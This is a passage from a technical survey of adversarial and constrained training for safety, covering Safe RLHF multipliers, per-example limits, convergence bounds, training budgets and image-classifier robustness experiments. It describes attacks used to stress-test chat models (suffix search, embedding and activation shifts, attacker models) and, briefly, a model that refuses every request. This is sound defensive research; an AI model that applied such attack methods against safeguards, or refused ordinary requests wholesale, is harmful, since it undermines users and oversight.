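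The main experiments fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so they have no adversary. One further run started from the λ = 2 model and adjusted λ for 20 training steps with batches of 16, which took less than an hour. λ rose while the model violated the limit and fell afterward. The result depended heavily on the limit. All scores below come from the same reward and cost models on the same test set, and higher is better.

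| Run | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted λ, limit 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adjusted λ, limit 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adjusted λ, limit 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adjusted λ, limit 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.6 | 0.1 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 changed helpfulness by almost 6 points. In a converged run over answer probabilities, such a small change would normally have little effect. Du and colleagues report that the 20 steps improved significantly on the λ = 2 model, and they chose 1.495 as the best setting. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the fixed λ = 3 run scores higher on both measures.

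### A limit on every example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own limit and multiplier. For safety, the model must stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary requests. Its probability of refusing must also be above one threshold on each harmful request and below another on each harmless one.

They recognise that ordinary multipliers can fail for networks, as in the three-behaviour example, and use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term. If v is an example's excess over its limit, the model's loss contains

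α·max(v + λ/(2α), 0)² − λ²/(4α)

where α is a fixed positive number. In the three-behaviour example with α = 0.5, answering carefully becomes the best behaviour for every λ between about 0.1 and 0.89. If λ starts at zero and takes small steps, it rises past 0.1, the model starts answering carefully, and λ stops changing.

Convergence still requires the model's minimisation to become more accurate as training goes on, but Hounie and colleagues take a few gradient steps for each update of λ. They also don't know in advance how large α must be, though their results were not very sensitive to it.

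They compared their method with a fixed penalty and with a single multiplier on the average. The table gives the distance from the helpful reference model (lower is better) and the share of answers to safety test prompts that a cost model rated harmless.

| Method | Distance from reference | Rated harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 71% ± 9 |
| Limit on the average, looser | 0.37 ± 0.04 | 53% ± 10 |
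| Limit on the average, tighter | 5 ± 1 | 78% ± 30 |
| Limit on every example | 0.2 ± 0.08 | 96% ± 2 |
| Relaxed limits, higher cost of relaxing | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 77% ± 2 |
| Relaxed limits, lower cost of relaxing | 0.087 ± less than 0.001 | 60% ± 1 |

The 30-point spread for the tighter average limit suggests that runs with the same settings reached very different solutions. In the last two rows, the method can loosen individual limits but incurs a quadratic penalty for doing so. This in turn puts a quadratic penalty on the multipliers, which makes the adversary's problem strongly concave, the easier case in the theory. Those runs varied little, but they produced more harmful answers. The test used existing prompts rather than attacks optimised against the finished models, so it doesn't measure their worst-case safety.

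### Weights on groups of data

Distributionally robust training also puts weights on examples or groups, but it has no limit to satisfy. The adversary can multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss) and rescale the weights to add up to one. The earlier bound for von Neumann's game gives an error of 0.1 after about 320 rounds with five groups. A short run has that many updates, but the bound also requires training the model to its optimum in every round, which a short run doesn't do.

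An unrestricted adversary would put all its weight on the worst example, which might have a wrong label. If it can give each example at most 20 times its ordinary weight, the worst-case loss is the average loss over the worst 5% of examples. Hounie and colleagues use this worst-5% average to measure constraint violations. For safety, it was 0.09 with a limit on every example and 0.31 with a limit on the average across all examples.

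When a penalty discourages unequal weights, the adversary's best weights also have an exact formula. Each is proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ sets the penalty's strength. But the adversary can reweight only the examples in the current batch. If the worst cases make up 1% of the data, 92% of batches of eight contain none of them.

In 2025, researchers published robust versions of DPO and RLHF in which the adversary shifts the distribution of the preference data. A convergence proof needs a class of policies that makes the model's side tractable, such as log-linear policies, where the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) and ψ is a fixed list of features of the prompt x and the answer y. DPO compares the log-probabilities of two answers to the same prompt, so the normalising constant cancels and leaves a linear function of θ. The loss is then convex in θ, and the min-max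 problem in which the adversary reweights the data is convex-concave.

A language model instead normalises its probabilities after every token. The two answers contain different tokens, so the normalising constants don't cancel, and the argument fails even if training changes only the last layer. RLHF is harder still, because its average reward isn't concave even for log-linear policies. Natural-gradient steps account for how the weights affect the answer probabilities. Li and colleagues note that these steps are equivalent to updating the probabilities directly if the policy has a separate weight for every answer to every prompt, but no language model has that many weights.

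DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) applied group weights to pre-training, where the groups were sources of text such as web pages, books and code. A small proxy model with 280 million parameters trained against an adversary that raised the weight of sources on which the proxy did worst relative to a reference model. This comparison kept the adversary from favouring text that is merely hard to predict. DoReMi then discarded the proxy and used the source weights, averaged over all training steps, to choose the mix of training data for a model with 8 billion parameters.

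Data-group weights can be averaged because the loss is linear in them. For any model θ, the loss under the averaged weights equals the average of the losses under the individual weights. The average of several data mixtures is also a valid data mixture, whereas averaging networks can fail. This doesn't prove that DoReMi's weights are optimal, since that would also require the proxy to have low regret, which gradient descent on a network doesn't guarantee. Whether weights found with a small model suit a larger one has to be tested separately by experiment.

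A developer could average λ in the same way and train a new model with that average. This would work well over answer probabilities. But in the three-behaviour example, the average would be close to 0.5, where the model still picks one of the extremes.

### λ in a short run

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλh

Here α is the step size for λ, and h is estimated with a moving average of recent costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to prompts with images, keeps the same rule. Because λ also appears on the right, a small λ changes slowly. With a constant excess h, the rule gives approximately

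1/λ after k updates = 1/λ₀ − αhk

If h = 1 and α = 0.01, λ needs about 100 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1 but about 900 to rise from 0.1 to 1. A run of a few hundred updates that starts at 0.1 would therefore end before the penalty on harm had much effect. An initial value that is too high also persists, because λ takes about 100 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 when the model is 1 below the limit.

Dai and colleagues changed these settings between their three rounds of training. The last column gives the approximate time λ takes to double when the average cost is 1 above the limit.

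| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Step size α | Passes | Updates to double λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 50 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 3 | 25 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 4 | 13 |

Over the three rounds, the share of answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Each round also used new preference data, and later rounds added prompts from people trying to break the model, so the fall can't be credited to λ alone. The step size of 0.5 in Li and colleagues' experiment would double λ within two updates.

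With such a small adversary, the developer can at least check whether λ has settled. At a saddle point, either the model is at the limit or it is below the limit and λ is zero. If λ is capped at Λ, its exploitability is Λ·max(h, 0) − λh, where h is the model's excess over the limit. The developer can estimate this by sampling answers from the frozen model. With Λ = 10, λ = 1 and h = 0.2, the exploitability is 1.8. For group weights with no further restriction, exploitability is the highest group loss minus the weighted average. These figures cover only the adversary's side, so the developer can't use them to tell whether better model weights exist or how the model behaves on prompts outside the sample.

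## How many steps a few passes give

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and goes through them three times in batches of 32. One pass takes 313 weight updates, so the run makes about 940 updates and computes gradients on 30,000 prompts, counting repeats. If an adversary takes ten ascent steps on every batch, each update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. The run then takes about 11 times as much compute as plain fine-tuning with the same number of updates.

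Many recipes need less computation than that. In a CAT batch, 8 of the 64 examples are harmful, so ten steps on them add 80 gradients to the 64 for the update, which a little more than doubles the computation. Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight ascent steps take about two-thirds of LAT's computation, so the adversary triples the total. The increase is no larger partly because each weight update also trains on the unperturbed inputs.

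He and colleagues reduced the computation per update by 29.6% on average, which would allow about 1.4 times as many updates for the same computation. They trained only 0.0118% as many parameters and computed the attack on a copy of the network with a quarter of the neurons removed from some layers. The attack was therefore optimized against a slightly different network from the one being trained, and the trained models were moderately less robust.

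### Comparing the run with the theory

For two-timescale GDA on a loss that is strongly concave in δ, the theoretical counts, ignoring constants, are κ²/ε² iterations with exact gradients or κ³/ε⁴ sampled gradients. With κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 iterations and 10 million sampled gradients. The example run has about 1/11 as many iterations and 1/330 as many sampled gradients. The iteration ratio understates the gap, because an exact gradient uses all 10,000 prompts and each update in the run uses only 32.

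The missing constants make the shortfall larger. With L = D = 1 and Φ starting 1 above its minimum, the inequalities in Lin and colleagues' proof limit the average squared gradient of Φ to about 4,600/T after T steps with exact gradients, so guaranteeing ε = 0.1 takes about 460,000 steps. After 940 steps, the proof guarantees only that the run has visited a point with a gradient of 2.2 or less. That is lower than the limit of about 6.3 that smoothness alone gives at the start, but far from 0.1.

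If constants are ignored, 30,000 sampled gradients correspond to a tolerance of ε ≈ 0.43. Training for ten times as long lowers this only to about 0.24, because ε is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of gradients.

All of these counts are upper bounds that hold for every loss satisfying the assumptions. A shorter run loses the guarantee but may still reach a nearly stationary point. Lin and colleagues cite a lower bound proportional to √κ/ε², about 320 here, which no gradient-based method can beat on every such problem. Some other methods, which solve a series of inner problems, need fewer steps and match this bound up to logarithmic factors. Since the figure of 320 also omits constants, it doesn't show that 940 steps are enough.

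The tolerance has no fixed meaning for a network, because writing each weight as one tenth of a new variable makes the gradient in the new variables ten times smaller without changing the function the network computes.

Short runs also can't save work on the inner problem by carrying one attack over from step to step, as two-timescale GDA does. In the example run, each prompt has its own attack and comes up three times, so an adversary that saved every attack and improved it by one step per visit would take three steps on each. With κ = 10, those three steps would shrink the gap between each saved attack and the worst one by about 14%. This is why methods such as CAT start a new attack for each batch and take several steps on it.

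### Published training budgets

The table lists the lengths of six published runs. Besides runs from earlier sections, it includes one from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), which used LAT to stop models from repeating private details in the documents they process.

| Run | Model | Adversary | Training length | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
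| CAT | Small open chat models | Shifts embeddings, 10 steps per update | 780 updates, 5 passes for most models | Fixed count |
| R2D2 | Chat model | Searches for suffixes, about 2,570 model runs per example | 2,000 updates | Fixed count |
| Duddu and He | Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, with low-rank adapters | Shifts activations at four layers, 8 steps per round | 60 rounds of 2 updates | Fixed count |
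| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Attacker language model, trained alongside the defender | Up to 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps or 48 hours |
| Dai and colleagues | Chat model | Multiplier λ | Three rounds of 3, 3 and 4 passes | Fixed count |
| Du and colleagues, adjusted λ | Model already trained with λ = 2 | Multiplier λ | 20 updates | Fixed count |

Each of these stopping rules is a limit that the developers set in advance, not a measure of convergence. Paulus and colleagues say the usual alternative to joint training is to alternate between training the attacker and the defender until some convergence criterion is met, but they stop their own runs when the budget runs out.

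Developers often choose the training budget by comparing results. Duddu and He ran an extensive grid search over their training settings to balance secrecy, task accuracy and general usefulness. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but it favours runs that stop before they damage usefulness, even if the worst-case loss is still falling. Ghiasvand and colleagues keep the model with the best validation accuracy, which has the same limitation.

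A fixed step count is also easy to copy, but a count that suits one model may be too small or too large for another. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) followed the original LAT training procedure to train four models for comparison with their own defence.

Update counts are hard to compare across recipes because step sizes differ. Duddu and He used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales gradients so that each update moves a trained parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 120 updates, no parameter in their adapters can move much more than 0.006 in total. Paulus and colleagues allowed about eight times as many updates, but their learning rate was 10⁻⁶, which adds up to only about 0.001 over all their updates. These sums are a rough guide, since a change in an adapter's thin matrices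 differs in size from the resulting change in the full weights.

The sum of the learning rates matters in theory too. *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound on the average squared gradient for ordinary training, and this bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the sum. A run with many tiny updates can therefore have a weaker guarantee than one with fewer, larger ones.

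### Ordinary training also misses stationary points

Networks trained without an adversary often don't reach stationary points either. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the training loss of an image classifier, ResNet-101, and a language model, Transformer-XL, levelled off while the gradient stayed away from zero. Their explanation is that the weights can keep moving while the share of time they spend in each region settles, so the average loss settles too.

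Other researchers had already described such motion. Chaudhari and Soatto argued in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2018) that the most likely paths of stochastic gradient descent resemble closed loops instead of random jitter around a point. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues found in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) that networks whose training is stable tend to do better on new data, even if their weights never stop moving.

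Noise from small batches doesn't fully explain the large gradients. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the gradient over the full batch. With a good optimizer, it fell during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2, and it rose on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, although the optimizers were still making steady progress. The paper concludes that a small gradient may be the wrong criterion for convergence in practice.

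One reason is the step size. On the loss hθ²/2, where h is the curvature, a gradient step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that the largest curvature of a network's loss typically hovers just above this limit, even when every step uses the whole training set. The loss goes up and down over short spans but keeps falling over long ones.

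A second reason, given in *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022), is that there may be no useful stationary point to reach. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive number doesn't change the output. The gradient of the ordinary loss is therefore perpendicular to those weights. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, and its gradient points exactly along the weights, so the two gradients can't cancel unless the weights are zero. Small constants inside real normalisation layers do create stationary points, but only at tiny weights, where the curvature is too high for gradient descent to settle. The loss can still fall a long way without training reaching a stationary point.

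### What a flat loss means with an adversary

In ordinary training, if the loss curve levels off at 0.2, the model's training loss is 0.2, whether or not the gradient is zero. The developer may have missed a better model, but knows the current model's loss and can use held-out data to check whether the model does as well on new examples.

In min-max training, the recorded loss is only a lower bound on Φ, so if the curve levels off at 0.2, Φ could be 0.2 or 4. Testing on held-out prompts with the same adversary doesn't solve this, because the adversary will miss the same kinds of attack there.

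An upper bound on Φ is available when the inner problem is easy. If f is strongly concave in δ with curvature of at least μ, and the permitted set doesn't restrict the adversary, then

Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ) ≤ ‖∇_δ f(θ, δ)‖²/(2μ)

With μ = 0.1 and an adversary gradient of length 0.1, Φ is at most 0.05 above the recorded loss. The developer could compute this limit at every update. But when the loss has several peaks in δ, the adversary's gradient gives no limit on Φ, because it can be zero at a peak lower than the highest one.

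Even in the easy case, a few ascent steps can leave a large part of the gap. With κ = 10 and a step size of 1/L, each step is guaranteed to remove at least a tenth of the remaining gap, so up to 43% can remain after eight steps and up to 35% after ten. Guaranteeing that at most 1% remains takes 44 steps, and each update in the example run would then need about 45 times as much compute as in plain fine-tuning.

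Further training can also do harm. In ordinary training, more steps usually lower the training loss, and the main risk is that the model does worse on new data. When the adversary is weak, more steps can raise Φ even on the training prompts, as they did in the role-play game. But if an attacker and a defender improve at the same rate, the recorded loss stays flat while Φ falls, so stopping when the curve flattens would end a run that was still making progress.

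### Learning-rate decay

Developers usually reduce the learning rate during a run, which flattens the loss curve whether or not training has settled. A common choice is the cosine schedule. At step t of T, the learning rate is

η_t = η₀(1 + cos(πt/T))/2

The learning rate starts at η₀ and ends near zero. The 940 updates of the example run add up to about 470 steps at η₀. The last 94 updates contribute about 0.8 of such a step, so the training curve would look flat over the final tenth of almost any run.

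If gradient descent minimizes the loss θ²/2 from θ = 1 with η₀ = 0.001 and a cosine schedule, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.195 in 940 updates, and by only 0.15% over the last 94. With a constant learning rate, the loss would reach 0.076 and still be falling by 17% over the last 94 updates. The cosine run looks finished, but the minimum is zero and its loss is more than twice that of the constant-rate run.

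An oscillating min-max run can freeze in the same way. On f = xy, GDA that starts at distance 1 from the solution and runs for 940 steps on a cosine schedule with η₀ = 0.01 ends at distance 1.02. Over the last 94 steps, it rotates less than half a degree around the solution. The norm of the joint gradient equals the distance from the solution, so it also ends slightly larger than it started.

In neural networks, the gradient can even grow as the learning rate falls. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) describes a language model with 120 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens with a cosine schedule. The model's gradient grew in the second half of training. A correction to the optimizer removed most of this growth and lowered the loss. In an image classifier, a similar correction removed the sharp increase at the end but left a slow rise throughout training.

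Normalisation and weight decay can produce this effect together. Suppose that the loss doesn't depend on the overall size of a block of weights w. The gradient g is then at right angles to w, so a step of size η increases ‖w‖² by η²‖g‖². Weight decay of strength c reduces it by about 2ηc‖w‖². The two effects balance when

‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2c/η)

If the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its value, the gradient at balance becomes ten times as large relative to the weights. A developer who expects the gradient to shrink towards the end of a run could therefore see it grow, even while the loss is improving.

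Decaying the step size can also help a run settle. In the role-play game with an adversary that tries both kinds of attack, a step size of 0.1 left θ jumping around zero and Φ near 1.23. Reducing the step size to 0.01 shrank the jumps to about 0.01 and lowered Φ to 1.02, close to its minimum. This curve flattens because the run has converged, but the curve of a frozen run looks the same at the end.

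Changing the learning rate and continuing to train can tell the two apart. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes a small network whose loss had stalled at about 0.082. Further training with a decaying learning rate lowered the loss only slightly, to just above 0.0815, which showed that large steps had not caused the stall. The network was stuck at a poor stationary point. To find out whether decay stopped a run early, a developer would instead raise the learning rate back to its starting value. In the θ²/2 example, the loss would begin falling again by about 0.2% per update. In adversarial training, this test covers only the attacks that the training adversary finds. If the role-play run restarted at its original step size, the recorded loss would stay at zero and Φ would stay near 4.

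## Experiments on image classifiers and generative networks

Image networks are small enough to train adversarially for a hundred passes or more, so researchers can see what happens long after a typical language-model run would stop. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021. They usually use CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, and let the adversary change each pixel by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remaining share.

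### A falling loss

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers with the method they justified by Danskin's theorem. For each CIFAR-10 image, the adversary used projected gradient descent (PGD), starting at a random permitted point and taking seven gradient steps of 2 pixel levels each. The loss on the altered training images fell steadily, and dropped sharply each time they reduced the step size for the weights. They took this as a sign that training was solving the min-max problem, although the theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly for their networks.

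Mądry and colleagues also examined the adversary, because a falling loss proves little if the adversary misses the worst attacks, as in the role-play game. For a handful of test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points and continued each run until its loss levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points would be, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. In the role-play game, by contrast, the two possible end points would have had losses near 0 and 4. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated higher maximum might exist that gradient steps rarely find.

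Attacks stronger than those used in training lowered accuracy further. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point to 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. These gaps of about four points roughly measure exploitability, in error rate instead of loss.

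Very small networks failed in another way: with PGD training they learned to predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Such a run can converge and still produce a useless model, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

### Measuring how well the adversary did

The training loss doesn't show how close the adversary came to a maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that does, at least locally. It is the largest further gain that the slope at the current alteration δ predicts for any move within the permitted set. With a limit of ε per pixel, it equals

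c = ε‖∇_δ f‖₁ − δ·∇_δ f

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 1, the slope is (0.3, −0.1) and the current alteration is (1, 0.5). Then c = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. If the adversary moves to (1, −1) and the slope stays the same, c is zero. For a loss that is concave in δ, the exploitability is at most c. For a network, c can also be zero at a low peak, so it shows only whether the adversary has finished climbing.

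Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer CIFAR-10 network against 20-step adversaries with different step sizes. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and in the last pass the values of c for these networks were concentrated nearest zero. The distribution of the loss was almost the same for every step size, so a developer watching only the loss could not have identified the most robust networks.

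They also found that c was much lower at pass 10 than at passes 60 and 100, so the inner problem became harder as training went on. When they used a single-step adversary for the first 20 of 120 passes, the final network was more robust. They turned this into a "dynamic" schedule in which the adversary stops climbing once c is below a threshold, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 passes. The table compares this schedule with a full-strength adversary and with a curriculum that gradually adds attack steps. The last column uses the C&W attack, which maximises a different loss.

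| Network and training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, full strength | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Small, curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Small, dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Large, full strength | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Large, curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Large, dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The dynamic schedule gained two to three points against PGD but less than one against C&W, so part of the gain may be limited to attacks similar to the one used in training.

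Their convergence theorem bounds the average squared gradient of Φ by two terms. The first shrinks like 1/√T over T steps. The second is 2M²c/μ, where c is the adversary's tolerance, μ is the curvature of the loss in δ, and M limits how fast the model's gradient changes with δ. With M = 1, μ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the second term is 0.2, which allows a gradient of length about 0.45 however long training lasts. The theorem assumes strong concavity in δ, which networks generally lack. A smaller c always tightens the bound, so the theorem doesn't explain why starting with a weak adversary improved the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples may keep a new network from learning useful features.

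### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked test error as well as training loss. Robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut at pass 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the training loss kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

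| Images | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 levels | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The network kept improving on the altered training images, so the optimisation was going well, but what it learned late in training didn't carry over to new ones. Ordinary classifiers usually keep improving on test images as training continues, or at least don't get much worse.

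Choosing the model with the lowest test error makes the result look better than it is. When Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop, a smaller network had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best model in hindsight. Stopping early also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, then a leading method, had a reported error of 43.4%. Plain PGD training with the same architecture and attack reached 42.3% at its best point, and the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

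They tried several other remedies. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their lowest error was higher. Larger networks had lower errors but showed the same gap between the best and final models. Penalties on large weights, and training on partly masked or blended images, didn't improve significantly on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier did, lowering the best error to 40.2%. But the error fluctuated so much from pass to pass that this gain also depended on stopping at the right time.

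### Single-step training and its collapse

A seven-step adversary needs eight gradient computations per weight update, and a single-step adversary needs two. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that one step can be enough if it starts from a random point. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-10, where the test attack took 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

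| Adversary in training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels, start at the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8 levels, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10 levels, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16 levels, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

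The two runs that ended at 0% had good accuracy on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to withstand the particular alterations that one attack step produces, but nearby ones still fool it. Accuracy under PGD quickly drops to zero even on the training images, whereas in robust overfitting the network still resists attacks on those images. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse by running PGD on a small batch of training images during the run, and stop when accuracy fell.

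Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that without one, a step always lands on the edge of the permitted range, so the network never trains on smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this with a modified ten-step adversary, which worked as well as the standard one (50.6% against 50.5%), and concluded that the variety of changes wasn't the key. It argues instead that a random start makes the total change smaller on average, which makes the single step's linear approximation more accurate. The random start still fails for larger permitted changes.

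*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that training with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Training without one recovered from several collapses when the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches each time, which suggests that success depends on the ability to recover. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from pass 20 to pass 70 but didn't prevent it. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reported that the existing fixes still did not adequately explain the mechanism. A short run can therefore look safe only because it ended before the collapse.

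The same experiments show that short runs can work. Wong and colleagues used a learning rate that rises from zero to a maximum over the first half of training and then returns to zero. With this schedule, training reached 45% robust accuracy in 10 passes against a seven-step adversary and in 15 against a single-step adversary, while the original recipe took 205. Longer training still helped, since the run that reached the 50.7% in the table took four times as long as the 10-pass run. The same type of network peaked at about 53% in the longer schedule of Rice and colleagues, though under a weaker attack. Most of the robustness therefore came in the first few dozen passes.

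### Generative networks that settle on one side

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator. Dou and Li (2021), in *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms*, trained small GANs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. With the Adam optimizer, the generator's gradient shrank to about zero, but the discriminator's stayed large. Even so, the generated images were good after 50,000 iterations.

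They explain this by noting that each generator needs a different discriminator, so no single discriminator is right for the whole run. They therefore make an assumption about the generator alone, that its descent direction never points away from some ideal generator, whatever the discriminator does. Under this assumption, they prove for a variant of Adam with an extragradient step that the generator's gradient becomes small if the discriminator's step size shrinks like 1/√k at step k.

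For d weights and exact gradients, the number of steps needed grows like d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The networks have about 215,000 weights, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to about 21 million steps if constants are ignored, far more than the experiments used. Dou and Li checked the assumption by measuring the angle along their runs. The generator alone satisfied it, but the two networks together did not. However, they used the final generator as the ideal one, which favours a positive result, and the runs visited only a small part of the weight space.

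This is also weaker than a small gradient of Φ. For f = θδ, the model's gradient is δ, which can be zero even when θ is far from the solution. If the defender's gradient vanishes against a changing attacker, the attacker may be weak at that moment.

Farnia and Ozdaglar give a reason why an adversary that lags behind could be useful. For losses that are strongly concave in δ, they compare updating both players simultaneously with fully solving the inner problem at each step. Their upper bound on the gap in worst-case loss between new data and training data is smaller for simultaneous updates, provided that both players have similar learning rates. Experiments on generative networks also favoured simultaneous updates. However, the convergence proof for two-timescale GDA requires the adversary to have a much larger step size than the model.

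### Batches that pull against each other

The explanations so far for trouble late in a run involve the adversary or the training data. In *AT-Field*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that even minimizing the training loss may fail to converge, because different batches of altered images pull the weights in opposite directions. They treat each training image as a player whose objective is to lower its own batch's loss. Images in the same batch share one loss, which serves as a potential, so gradient descent can converge.

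For images in different batches, they approximate each batch's loss by a straight line over one small update. The two losses then either fall together or move in opposite directions, which means the players have no common potential. They show that the losses move in opposite directions when two images have nearly the same internal features but different labels. If the network gives both images probability p of being a cat and 1 − p of being a dog, the cat image's loss is −ln p and the dog image's is −ln(1 − p). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cat image's loss from 0.69 to 0.51 and raises the dog image's from 0.69 to 0.92. Adversarial images are more prone to this conflict because an attack moves an image's features towards another class.

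The argument that conflict prevents convergence is weak. Suppose two batches have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², like the two attacks in the role-play game. Their gradients have opposite signs whenever θ is between −1 and 1, but in that game smaller steps brought θ close to zero. The sum of the two losses is a potential for the whole dataset, so training converges with a decaying learning rate. With more than two classes, the network can also lower both images' losses at once by taking probability away from a third class.

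AT-Field pairs each adversarial image with the unaltered training image whose features are most similar, and adds the paired image's loss to the same update with a weight of 0.1. Xu and colleagues added this to TDAT, a fast method from 2024, and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.1% on unaltered images and from 48.3% to 48.6% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.3% to 59.4%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.6% to 26.5%. Pairing images at random, or with the least similar image, removed the benefit. This supports the matching rule, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the weights had been cycling. Training also took 20–50% more computation.

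Their results also update two older findings. First, for nine fast methods on CIFAR-10, the final model's accuracy under each attack was within about one percentage point of the best model's, so robust overfitting was much milder than in Rice and colleagues' runs. Second, tripling TDAT's training from 50 to 150 passes raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 55.6% to 57.1%.

### What carries over to language models

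The number of passes used for image classifiers doesn't transfer directly to language models. With batches of 128, ten passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make about 3,900 updates, five times as many as CAT uses. These classifiers also start from random weights and must learn to recognise objects while under attack, whereas a chat model has already been trained to respond to requests and has to change how it responds to some of them. Wang and colleagues' advice to start with a weak adversary is based on how features form early in training, so it may not apply to a pre-trained model.

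Robust overfitting appeared after about a hundred passes over the same images. A language model trained for three to five passes probably stops too early to show it, unless there are so few harmful requests that the model can memorise them. An attacker that keeps writing new prompts reduces this risk, much as extra images did in the experiments by Rice and colleagues.

The weak-adversary failure is more relevant to short runs because it doesn't require long training. A defender can learn to refuse one family of disguised requests while the attacker's success rate falls to zero, and only a stronger attack on the training prompts would reveal that the defender is still vulnerable. When the adversary shifts embeddings, a developer can also compute Wang and colleagues' measure from the adversary's loss with one extra gradient. When the adversary writes prompts in text, there is no gradient between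 one prompt and another, and the evidence that separate local maxima of the adversary's loss have similar values comes only from small changes to pixels.

Detecting any of these effects also takes a large test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so Rice and colleagues could easily detect an 8.2-point rise in error. On the 40 harmful requests that Xhonneux and colleagues used, the same rise would be a difference of about three requests.

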